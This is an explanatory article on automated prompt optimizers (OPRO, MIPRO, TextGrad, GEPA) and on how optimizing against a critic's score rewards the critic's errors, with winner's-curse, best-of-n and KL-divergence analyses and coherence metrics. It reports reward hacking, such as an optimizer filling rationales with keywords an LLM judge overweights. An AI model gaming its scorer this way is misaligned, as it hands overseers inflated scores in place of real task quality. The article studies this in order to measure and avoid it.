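# Optimizing prompts against a critic's score: how the metric decides what the optimizer produces

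## How does a program improve a prompt by score?

A prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do. Some prompts are used in only one conversation, but a company might store a set of instructions and send it to the model with every new document or customer message. The wording matters more than one would expect. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested different opening phrases on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. Google's PaLM 2-L model solved 71.8% of the test problems after "Let's think step by step" and only 49.4% after "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step".

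Engineers can rarely predict differences like that, so they look for good prompts by trial and error. A prompt optimizer is a program that automates this search by proposing versions of a prompt, testing them, and keeping the ones that score best. It changes only the prompt's text, not the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The scores come from a critic, which can be a comparison with known answers, a piece of code, or another language model with a rubric.

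Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, state the task as a search for the highest average score. In slightly simplified notation:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu\big(M(p,x_i),\,m_i\big)$$

Here *p* is a prompt, *x<sub>i</sub>* is one of *N* cases, and *M(p, x<sub>i</sub>)* is the model's output for that case with that prompt. The metric *μ* turns the output into a number, using any extra information *m<sub>i</sub>* about the case, such as the correct answer. *μ* has to measure everything the team cares about, because anything it leaves out doesn't affect which prompt is chosen.

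### One turn of the loop

Suppose a team wants a prompt that makes a language model propose research hypotheses. The team has forty research questions but no list of right answers, so it builds a critic, which is a second language-model call with a rubric for two ratings from 0 to 10, coherence and novelty. Coherence is how well the parts of the hypothesis fit together and follow from one another. Novelty is how much the hypothesis differs from a stated set of earlier work. The rubric doesn't cover whether any evidence supports the hypothesis.

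The team starts with a plain prompt: "Propose a hypothesis that could answer this question." The optimizer runs it on a few of the questions, for example five, and the critic rates the five hypotheses. Another language model then receives the prompt, the hypotheses and the ratings, perhaps with the critic's comments, and writes a revised prompt. The revision might add an instruction to connect two fields that researchers seldom connect. The optimizer runs the revised prompt on the same five questions, and the critic rates the new hypotheses. If the ratings rise, the optimizer adds the revised prompt to the pool from which later revisions start. Otherwise, it discards the revised prompt. The optimizer repeats this process until the budget of model calls runs out, and nobody on the team needs to read a hypothesis along the way.

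### Four optimizers

Yang and colleagues built OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), an optimizer whose only feedback on an instruction is its score. They gave a language model the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, plus three sample problems, and asked for a new instruction that would score higher. Each step produced eight new instructions, which were scored by accuracy on a small set of training problems with known answers. One run started from "Let's solve the problem" at 60.5%, reached "Let's do the math!" at 78.2% by the sixth step, and reached "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" at 80.2% on step 107. The growing history of scored instructions seems to help. When the same researchers asked for 50 instructions at once, with only the starting phrase's score to build on, none beat the starting phrase.

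MIPRO, from Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, optimizes the prompts in programs that chain several model calls. Only the final output is scored, so it is unclear which prompt was responsible for the score. MIPRO first runs the program on training inputs and saves the runs whose final output scores above a threshold as candidate demonstrations, which are worked examples placed in the prompt. A language model then writes candidate instructions, using summaries of the data and the program. Next, MIPRO tries combinations of instructions and demonstrations on small batches. It chooses them with a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested combinations from the scores of tested ones. At intervals it tests the leading combinations on the full training set. MIPRO therefore uses the metric both to select demonstrations and to compare combinations, and an output that the metric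 overrates can end up in the prompt as an example to imitate.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) adds written criticism. One model call criticizes the output, a second turns that criticism into a paragraph of advice on improving the prompt, and a third rewrites the prompt accordingly. The paper calls this advice a "textual gradient", after the gradient in neural-network training, which gives the direction in which to change each weight. In the reasoning experiments, GPT-4o criticized the output of a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Each run took 12 rounds of three training examples, and a new prompt replaced the old one only if it did better on separate validation cases. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on an object-counting task and from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K.

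*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, is the most elaborate of the four. It splits the training cases into two sets, one for producing feedback and one for selecting among candidates. In each turn, GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, runs it on a small batch from the feedback set, and records the execution trace (the model's reasoning, tool calls and their results). A feedback function returns a score and text, which may include compiler errors or the rubric items that the output failed. A "reflection" model receives all of this and rewrites the prompt. If the new version beats its parent on the same batch, GEPA scores it on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.

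Which prompt should GEPA revise next? The obvious choice is the one with the best average, but a search that always does this tends to get stuck refining one idea. GEPA draws from a Pareto frontier instead. In general, a candidate is on the Pareto frontier if no other candidate does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. GEPA narrows this to candidates that hold the top score on at least one case. With invented scores for four prompts on four cases:

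| Prompt | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **9** | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5.75 |
| B | 6 | **8** | **8** | 6 | 7.00 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6 | **7** | 6.50 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.50 |

Prompt D drops out because B matches or beats it on every case. A stays despite having the worst average because it has the best score on case 1. GEPA then picks a parent at random, weighted by the number of cases each prompt leads, so it picks B half the time and A and C a quarter of the time each. At the end, it returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set. This frontier compares prompts across cases and does not trade one criterion, such as coherence, against another.

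On six tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA raised the average test score from 45.23 to 54.85. MIPROv2, the successor of MIPRO, reached 47.84. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, reached 48.91 with several times as many runs, though it beat GEPA on competition mathematics. On four of the tasks, GEPA gained 12.44 points over the starting prompts, while a variant that always revised the best prompt so far, instead of choosing from the frontier, gained 6.05.

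These are good results, but most of the benchmarks, like mathematics and fact-finding questions, have checkable answers. That makes the results weaker evidence about a task like hypothesis-writing.

By 2026 companies were using such optimizers on live products. DSPy, an open-source framework for building programs from model calls, includes both MIPROv2 and GEPA. DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* describes how Shopify moved a task from GPT-5 to a small Qwen model and optimized the prompt with GEPA, which made the system about 75 times cheaper and twice as reliable. A list of production users on DSPy's site puts a Shopify saving at about 550 times and links to the same talk. The two figures may describe different comparisons, and the smaller model presumably accounts for much of either saving. GEPA's *use cases* page lists a Google command, `adk optimize`, that runs GEPA on a developer's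 agent. It also describes how Microsoft AI used GEPA to tune the prompt of a language-model judge that filters training data, with about 2,000 human labels as the target. The GEPA project reports more than 50 production uses by its own count, which does not show how carefully each team checked its score.

### The number and the comment

An optimizer can use a critic's score to choose which prompts to keep, and the critic's written comments to guide which prompts it tries next.

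OPRO gives the optimizing model scores but no comments, so it has to use the scores both to rank prompts and to guide revisions, and they are a poor guide to what to revise. Yang and colleagues tried also showing the model the cases that earlier instructions had got wrong. The results hardly changed, and they concluded that wrong answers alone do not reveal the cause of the error. A comment can supply the cause. In DSPy's tutorial on optimizing a prompt for writing haiku, the metric returns a zero for a poem that names the season, together with the sentence "Don't reference the input season verbatim." A model can write the missing instruction from that sentence in one attempt.

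When a metric returns no text, GEPA uses a sentence that repeats the score as feedback, according to the documentation for *Dspy.GEPA* in DSPex, a port of DSPy. LangWatch, which sells evaluation tools, therefore recommends GEPA for metrics that return written feedback and MIPROv2 for metrics that return only a number.

An inaccurate score does more harm than a bad comment. A bad comment leads to a poor revision, but an accurate score then rejects that revision, so only one turn is lost. If the score is inaccurate, no later step can reject the result. TextGrad doesn't verify its comments. *TextualVerifier* (2025) added a step in which several model calls vote on the reasoning, and accuracy rose modestly, from 68.2% to 70.4%.

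In the TextGrad experiments on arithmetic and counting, GPT-4o wrote the comments, but the score came from known answers, so it could expose bad advice in the comments. The hypothesis team's critic supplies both the comments and the score. If that critic overrates specialist vocabulary, it will recommend more of it in its comments, and its ratings will then make the revised prompt look like an improvement.

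### Where the score comes from

The most reliable scores come from labeled answers, where somebody has recorded the right output for each case and the metric compares the model's output with it. In *Prompt Optimization for Language Models with DSPy GEPA*, Azarkhalili ran GEPA on mathematics problems and raised the number of correct answers from 47 to 52 out of 90, for less than 50 cents. The sampling error on 90 problems is about five percentage points, so the gain may be partly luck. Even with labeled answers, the metric can give credit for wrong ones. The notebook's comparison function ignores everything after the decimal point, so 14.9 matches 14.4. It also turns any answer without digits into zero, so a model that answers B to a multiple-choice question gets full marks when the correct answer is C.

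Program checks don't need reference answers, only properties that code can test. DSPy's full haiku metric counts lines and syllables and looks for first-person pronouns, adjectives, articles and the present tense, among other things. Optimizing the prompt with GEPA raised the small model GPT-5.4-nano's score on this metric from 78.1% to 90.1%, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 82.4% with the original prompt. The optimized prompt states many of the same checks as rules, including exact syllable counts, few articles and no first person. DSPy's summary is that "the optimizer selects for what the metric rewards", and this metric rewards form, so a dull poem can pass every check.

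The third source is a critic that the team builds itself, usually a model with a rubric. Teams use one when they have no labels, or when the task is open-ended and has no single right answer. For example, many different hypotheses could be worth testing, and code cannot identify which ones. According to DSPy's documentation, five or ten unlabeled inputs may be enough to start.

The critic in *UPA* (2026) is just a short prompt that presents two responses and asks for one of five verdicts, from "A much better" to "B much better", with a warning not to favor whichever response comes first. The search gets all its information about quality from this critic. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop et al., 2026) notes a similar dependence in another label-free method, the Prompt Duel Optimizer, whose signal is only as good as the model doing the evaluating.

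Some systems use both human labels and a model judge. Microsoft's, described above, tuned its judge on human labels before using it. The hypothesis team has skipped that step, and its critic's ratings depend on a rubric and a model's interpretation of it.

### When the score rises and the work does not improve

The optimizer maximizes a proxy score, which stands in for task quality. Task quality is how well the output serves the team's purpose, judged by evidence the optimizer did not use. For the hypothesis team, the proxy score combines the coherence and novelty ratings. Task quality would be closer to what a researcher in the field concludes after checking a hypothesis against the literature.

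The optimizer searches for prompts that improve the proxy score, whether or not those prompts do the task better. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by inverting GEPA's score so that the search favored prompts that made a model fail, while requiring each prompt to keep all the information needed for the task. GEPA produced instructions mixed with irrelevant facts about honey and the Nile, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 76% to 10%.

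An exploit is a behavior that raises the proxy score without raising task quality. Returning a blank page, for example, would exploit the first haiku metric in DSPy's tutorial, which gives zero to a poem that names the season and full marks to everything else. (The tutorial presents the metric as a toy, and the fuller version counts lines.) Reward hacking is optimization that raises the proxy score through exploits while task quality stagnates or falls. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers first studied agents that collected reward through flaws in the reward function without completing the task (*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, 2025). Wahi (2026) extends the analysis to persistent prompts in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which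 holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

The label covers several mechanisms, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining them into one rate. A system may tamper with the program that scores it, exploit errors in a learned scorer, or neglect whatever nobody measures. The last two could happen with the hypothesis team, because its critic may misjudge coherence and novelty and does not measure evidence.

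Overfitting is a different fault, though people often confuse the two. A prompt overfits when it suits the cases in the optimizer's sample but does worse on new ones. Yang and colleagues found that training accuracy was often 5 to 20 percentage points above test accuracy, with a scorer that simply checked answers. In a variant of GEPA that merges parts of different prompts, the prompt selected for an instruction-following benchmark did worse on the test set than the starting prompt, scoring 28.23 against 36.90. To be selected, it must have at least matched the starting prompt on the selection cases.

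*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an account of self-improving agents, describes both faults. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimizer exploited this by rewriting the prompt so that every rationale opened with boilerplate full of them. The developers also overfitted the judge. They tuned it on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 repositories it agreed 51.9% of the time.

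The usual remedy for overfitting is a holdout, a set of cases the optimizer never uses, which works because overfitting comes from the sample. An exploit like the keyword boilerplate can survive a holdout, since the same critic scores the new cases and rewards the same keywords. If the hypothesis team tests its optimized prompt on forty new research questions, it will learn whether the prompt suited only the first forty, but not whether the hypotheses have any evidence behind them, because the critic still doesn't check for evidence.

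## Why does choosing the highest score also choose the critic's errors?

A prompt can get a high score because it is good or because the score is wrong in its favor. An optimizer that keeps the highest-scoring prompt selects for both. How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. Averaging over more test cases shrinks chance error, which varies from one set of cases to the next, but not systematic error, which goes in the same direction on every case.

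### Chance error

Suppose an optimizer tests 100 prompts that are all equally good. Each prompt gets 20 pass/fail cases and has a true pass rate of 50%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{20}}\approx 0.112,$$

or 11.2 percentage points. Any single prompt is as likely to score too high as too low. But the optimizer keeps the best of the 100, and the largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The winner will therefore look about 28 points too good, with a pass rate near 78%, although no prompt is better than any other.

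*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so tends to overpay.

Testing more prompts increases the inflation slowly, to about 36 points with 1,000 prompts. Testing each prompt on more cases reduces it. With 400 cases per prompt, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and the best of 100 prompts scores only about 6 points too high. Real optimizers test related prompts on the same cases, so the scores tend to rise and fall together and the inflation is usually smaller than these figures. A holdout exposes the inflation, because the winner's pass rate on new cases would fall back to about 50%.

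### Systematic error

Suppose the hypothesis team's critic adds one point to any hypothesis full of specialist vocabulary. If one prompt asks for such vocabulary and its hypotheses are actually half a point worse than those from a plain prompt, the critic will still score them half a point higher.

Suppose also that individual ratings have a standard deviation of two points. If the optimizer compares the two prompts on five cases each, the worse prompt wins about 65% of the time. This rises to 79% with 20 cases and more than 99.9% with 400, because extra cases reduce the random variation that sometimes lets the better prompt win.

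### How much of a high score is real?

Let *Q* be a prompt's quality, *E* the error in its score, and *S = Q + E* the score, each measured from its average. Suppose *Q* and *E* are independent and normally distributed. The team wants to know the expected quality of a prompt with score *S*.

One way to find out is to look for the number *b* that makes the remainder *Q − bS* uncorrelated with *S*. Because *Q* and *E* are independent, the covariance of *Q* with *S* is just Var(*Q*), so

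$$\operatorname{Cov}(Q-bS,\;S)=\operatorname{Var}(Q)-b\,\big(\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(E)\big)=0.$$

For jointly normal variables, no correlation means independence. The remainder therefore averages zero whatever the score is, and solving for *b* gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S]=S\times\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}.$$

The fraction of a prompt's lead that is real equals the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from quality. If quality and error vary equally, a prompt that scores two points above the mean is, on average, one point better than the mean. In the example with 100 equal prompts, quality did not vary, so none of the winner's lead was real.

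The error variance has a chance part, which shrinks as the number of cases grows, and a systematic part, which doesn't. If the standard deviation is 3 points for quality across prompts, 3 points for the critic's bias for or against a prompt, and 50 points for scores on individual cases, then with 20 cases per prompt, about 6% of a lead reflects better quality. That share rises to 37% with 400 cases and 50% with unlimited cases. Only a change to the critic could raise it further.

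Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that if this were the only kind of error, a higher score would always mean higher expected quality, though by less than the score suggests. Yet in their experiments quality eventually fell while the score kept rising, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must fail in practice. The errors might not be normally distributed, or they might not be independent of quality.

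### When a few errors are very large

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked what happens if one keeps only outputs that score above a threshold and raises that threshold without limit. They assumed, as above, that the score is quality plus an independent error.

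If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the surviving outputs rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected quality falls back to the average of all outputs. A very high score can come from good quality plus a moderate error, or from one enormous error. When the error is heavy-tailed, the enormous error is far more likely, so an extreme score carries almost no information about quality.

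Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, trained to predict which outputs people prefer. One model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, but its rewards for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. Light-tailed rewards, such as normally distributed ones, suggest that a reward model's errors are also light-tailed but don't prove it.

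A rating from 0 to 10 has a ceiling, so it can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. This should reassure the hypothesis team only a little, because the result for light tails also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say that this assumption seems to fail in practice. When a critic's largest errors fall on bad outputs, choosing the highest score can do serious damage even on a bounded scale.

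### A model with five outputs

Wahi gives an example small enough to compute exactly. A model can produce only five outputs, and two critics score them:

| Output | Probability | Task quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

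Proxy A is nearly right about a, b and c, which make up 96% of the model's outputs. It badly overrates d and e, which are rare. A team that checked proxy A on 30 ordinary outputs would have an 86% chance of not seeing e.

Best-of-n draws *n* outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score. It returns a given output when all *n* draws score no higher than that output and at least one draw equals it. Let *F<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than output *i*, with the outputs in order of proxy score. Then

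$$\Pr(\text{best-of-}n\text{ returns }i)=F_i^{\,n}-F_{i-1}^{\,n}.$$

Under proxy A, the values of *F* are 0.5, 0.8, 0.96, 0.995 and 1. With eight draws, for example, the chance of getting c is 0.96<sup>8</sup> − 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or about 55%. The same formula gives the rest:

| Draws (*n*) | Average proxy score | Average task quality | Chance of c | Chance of e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 16% | 0.5% |
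| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 55% | 4% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 49% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 2% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0% | 99% |

Up to eight draws, optimization helps a great deal because more draws make c more likely to appear. After that, d and e appear often enough to displace c, and at 100 draws best-of-n returns one of them 98% of the time. The critic makes the same errors on d and e in every row, but a small search rarely reaches them. Somebody watching only the proxy score would see steady improvement.

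Proxy B makes its worst error on the model's most common output. It gives 0.90 to output a, which is worthless and makes up half of what the model produces. Any amount of optimization against this proxy lowers task quality, which falls from 0.31 with one draw to 0.18 with two and 0.05 with four, while the proxy score rises from 0.75 to 0.89.

Wahi also includes a rough stand-in for a prompt, which can shift the model's outputs only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. Under proxy A, this limit keeps task quality at 0.60 even at the largest shift allowed, because the stand-in can't concentrate all the outputs on e. Under proxy B, quality drops to 0.04, because the exploit is already common and a limited shift is enough to reach it. Real prompts may not behave like this stand-in, and the paper reports no new experiments with language models. But the arithmetic shows that a modest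 search is safer against rare errors than against common ones.

### When is optimization harmless?

Some scoring errors don't change which prompt wins. If a critic adds 0.2 to every output's score, the ranking stays the same. An error that depends only on the question is also harmless, provided every prompt is tested on the same questions.

A prompt optimizer needs more than a correct ranking of individual outputs, however, because it compares averages. Suppose one prompt produces two hypotheses of quality 5, while another produces one of quality 1 and one of quality 8. The first prompt is better on average, at 5 against 4.5. If the critic's score were the square of the quality, it would rank all the hypotheses correctly but give the second prompt a higher average, at 32.5 against 25.

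In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues studied whether a proxy can be unhackable. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarizes their result as showing that a nontrivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. A policy is a way of producing outputs, such as a model with a particular prompt. A short rubric for coherence and novelty is very unlikely to meet that condition.

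An imperfect proxy can still be useful over some range. Khalaf and colleagues worked out what can happen as optimization increases. They replace each proxy score with its percentile *u* among the model's ordinary outputs, so that *u* runs from 0 to 1. Under best-of-n, the percentile of the winner has density *nu<sup>n−1</sup>*, which piles up near 1 as *n* grows. They prove that, whatever the relation between percentile and quality, average quality changes direction at most once as *n* increases, as long as quality is bounded. That leaves four patterns. Which one occurs depends on whether quality rises or falls with the score at the two ends of the scale:

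| Pattern | Among the lowest scores, quality | Among the highest scores, quality | With more optimization, average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises or is flat | rises or is flat | rises |
| Reward hacking | rises | falls | rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | falls | rises | falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | falls or is flat | falls or is flat | falls |

(The theorem treats *n* as any positive number, so a peak can lie below *n* = 1, where nobody can run the procedure. Proxy B is such a case. Its formula has a peak near *n* = 0.5, and anyone drawing whole outputs sees only the decline.)

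If a critic is right about ordinary outputs, the important question is whether quality still rises with the score among the outputs it rates highest. A validation test on typical outputs provides little evidence of this, because few of them score that high. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with 60,000 responses to one request. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top scorers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when this reversal covered only the top 5%, a softer rule that sometimes returns an output other than the top scorer achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 draws onward.

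HedgeTune, an algorithm for choosing the right amount of optimization, needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores, because the proxy score alone can't show where the true score peaks. This also matters for any rule about when to stop a prompt optimizer.

### Measuring the curve

Most later work builds on a measurement by Gao and colleagues. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used those labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used either best-of-n or reinforcement learning to optimize a language model's outputs against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

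They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution of outputs, *π*, and the original one, *π*<sub>0</sub>:

$$D=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

For each output, the logarithm gives how much more likely that output has become, and the sum averages this over what the new system produces. *D* is zero if nothing has changed. With *d* = √*D*, the gold scores followed these curves:

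$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola. The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this form using data with up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

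Larger proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores and smaller declines. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher gold score but showed about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning worked much like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score reached at a given divergence. The researchers warn that this last finding may depend on their settings.

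They attribute part of the shortfall to the regression effect described earlier and the eventual decline mostly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. A rubric critic could fail similarly when an optimized prompt produces text the team didn't anticipate when writing the rubric.

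*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score.

Aouad and colleagues added the amount of preference data to the picture. In their model, *C* comparisons and a divergence of at most *K* can raise average quality by no more than

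$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2\rho C)\}},$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of quality and *ρ* is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm of the data, further optimization can't raise the ceiling, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached with each proxy grew roughly as √log *C*, where *C* is the number of comparisons, although log *C* fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. Either way, the returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √log *C* by only about 40%.

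These studies optimized outputs or weights, not persistent prompts, and their proxies were reward models trained on comparisons. A language model scoring with a rubric didn't learn its preferences from such a dataset, so the formulas' exact numbers don't apply to it. The general pattern, gains followed by losses, is more likely to apply, because it requires only that some of the critic's highest scores be seriously wrong.

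### What does a limit on distance guarantee?

If optimization does harm by moving far from ordinary outputs, then limiting the distance seems like a natural protection. Best-of-n comes with a limit of this kind:

$$D\le \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The right-hand side is about 1.2 for 8 draws, 3.6 for 100 and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues, like many others, treated it as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs and the critic prefers one, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, for any number of draws. In the five-output model under proxy A, the divergence never exceeds log(1/0.005), about 5.3, which is the divergence of a system that always returns e.

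Wahi turns a limit on distance into a limit on the proxy gap, which is the average proxy score minus the average task quality. Suppose the critic's error on any single output lies within a range of width *W*. If *g* is the proxy gap after optimization and *g*<sub>0</sub> the gap before it, then

$$|g-g_0|\le W\sqrt{D/2}.$$

The proof has two steps. First, replacing one distribution with another changes the average of a quantity with range *W* by at most *W* times the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outputs. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(*D*/2).

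The bound is loose for proxy A, whose errors run from −0.10 to +0.90, so *W* is 1. With eight draws, the two formulas together limit the gap's growth to 0.78, while the actual growth is 0.10. From 20 draws on, the calculated limit is larger than *W* and gives no information, because the gap can never change by more than *W*. To guarantee growth of no more than 0.1, the team would have to keep *D* below 0.02, but the best-of-n formula gives a *D* of 0.19 for two draws.

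Distance is also an unreliable way to rank methods by risk. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the critic gives 1 to the second output and 0 to the others. Two methods can each either keep these probabilities or change them, the first to 70%, 15% and 15%, and the second to 33.3%, 40% and 26.7%. The first method can move about twenty times as far, with a divergence of 0.280 against 0.013, but it moves away from the overrated output, so its largest possible proxy gap is the original 0.33. The second method moves toward that output and can reach a gap of 0.40.

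### Why a shorter prompt isn't a smaller change

Limiting the length of the prompt doesn't guarantee the same protection. The bound on the proxy gap depends on how much the outputs change, and the length of an instruction doesn't determine that. The seven-word instruction "Use as many specialist terms as possible" could change nearly every hypothesis the model writes, while a page of background could change very few. Yang and colleagues found that even the choice between short opening phrases made a large difference to accuracy.

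A length limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, but that alone doesn't give a useful estimate of the divergence. Wahi makes this argument from the definitions and doesn't measure the effect. A team could in principle measure the divergence by comparing the probabilities of whole outputs under the old and new prompts. But companies that host models may not provide these probabilities, and estimates for long texts can be noisy and require a lot of computation.

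The log *n* bound also guarantees less when best-of-n is combined with prompt optimization, because it then limits the distance from the optimized prompt's outputs, not the original's. KL divergences don't simply add up, so the team can't get the total distance by summing the two steps. The new prompt may already have made an exploit common. In the five-output model under proxy A, eight draws return e only 4% of the time. If a revised prompt first raised the probability of e from 0.5% to 20%, eight draws would return it 83% of the time.

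## What does a coherence score reward?

Half of the hypothesis team's proxy score is a rating for coherence, but a false explanation can be just as coherent as a true one. Here are two explanations of the European summer:

- In July, Europe is closer to the Sun. The Sun therefore heats Europe more strongly. The extra heat brings summer to Europe.
- In July, Europe tilts toward the Sun. The Sun therefore heats Europe more strongly. The extra heat brings summer to Europe.

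The explanation from distance is false, since the Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July. Yet each of its sentences leads to the next, just as in the explanation from tilt. The error affects the score only if the critic detects it, which takes some knowledge of astronomy, and then lowers its rating. A rubric that asks only about coherence doesn't call for either step.

### Ways to compute coherence

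The hypothesis team gives a language model a rubric and asks for a rating. Such rubrics can be very short. In *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (2021), evaluators of machine-written story continuations answered yes, somewhat or no to whether each one would "flow coherently from the prompt and stay on-topic". Other questions covered grammar, fluency and interest, but not truth, which is reasonable for fiction. A judge's rationale in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) applies similar standards. It calls a children's story coherent, with "a logical flow from drying off to asking for a snack", and goes on to praise the consistent characters and correct grammar. (In the story, a girl shakes her head while saying how tasty her apple is.)

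The score can be the single number the model writes, or an average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the weighted score is 7.4. The weighted score reflects smaller differences between texts, including ones unrelated to quality.

The easiest way to raise a rubric rating is probably to add confident connectives, such as "therefore" and "which explains why". These present one sentence as following from another, and a critic may reward them without checking whether it does. An optimizer could get them with the instruction "Link every step to the one before it." Because that is also good advice, nobody could tell from the prompt alone whether it improved the reasoning or only the wording.

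Coherence can also be computed without a rubric, by measuring how similar neighboring sentences are. A program turns each of the *n* sentences into a vector, *v<sub>i</sub>*, and averages the cosine similarity of each neighboring pair:

$$C=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{v_i\cdot v_{i+1}}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_{i+1}\rVert}.$$

Suppose the vectors count nouns. In the false explanation of summer, the opening sentence contains July, Europe and Sun, and the next contains Sun and Europe. They share two nouns, so their similarity is 2/(√3 × √2), or 0.82. The next pair shares only Europe and scores 0.41, so the average is 0.61. The true explanation has the same nouns in the same places, so it also scores 0.61.

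Repetition is the easiest way to raise this score. "Europe is warm in July. July is warm in Europe" gets a perfect 1. Many systems instead take their vectors from a neural network, which places sentences with related meanings close together. The two explanations would then get slightly different scores, but the difference would reflect how words like "closer" and "tilts" relate to the words around them, not the Earth's actual position in July.

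A third approach uses the probability that a language model assigns to the text. For a text of *T* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the average log-probability is

$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

A higher *L* means that the text is more predictable. (Researchers often report perplexity, *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>, for which lower is better.) Generic statements are an easy way to raise *L*, because a model can easily predict a phrase like "further research is needed". True statements do not necessarily score higher than false ones, because a misconception that is common in the model's training text may be more predictable than the correct account.

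One refinement is to measure how much the preceding text *c* helps to predict a sentence *s*:

$$\log P(s\mid c)-\log P(s).$$

Generic sentences now score low because they are likely with or without the context. But a copy of an earlier sentence scores high because the context makes the repeated words far more likely. "The Sun therefore heats Europe more strongly" would also score well after either opening.

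### Fluent nonsense

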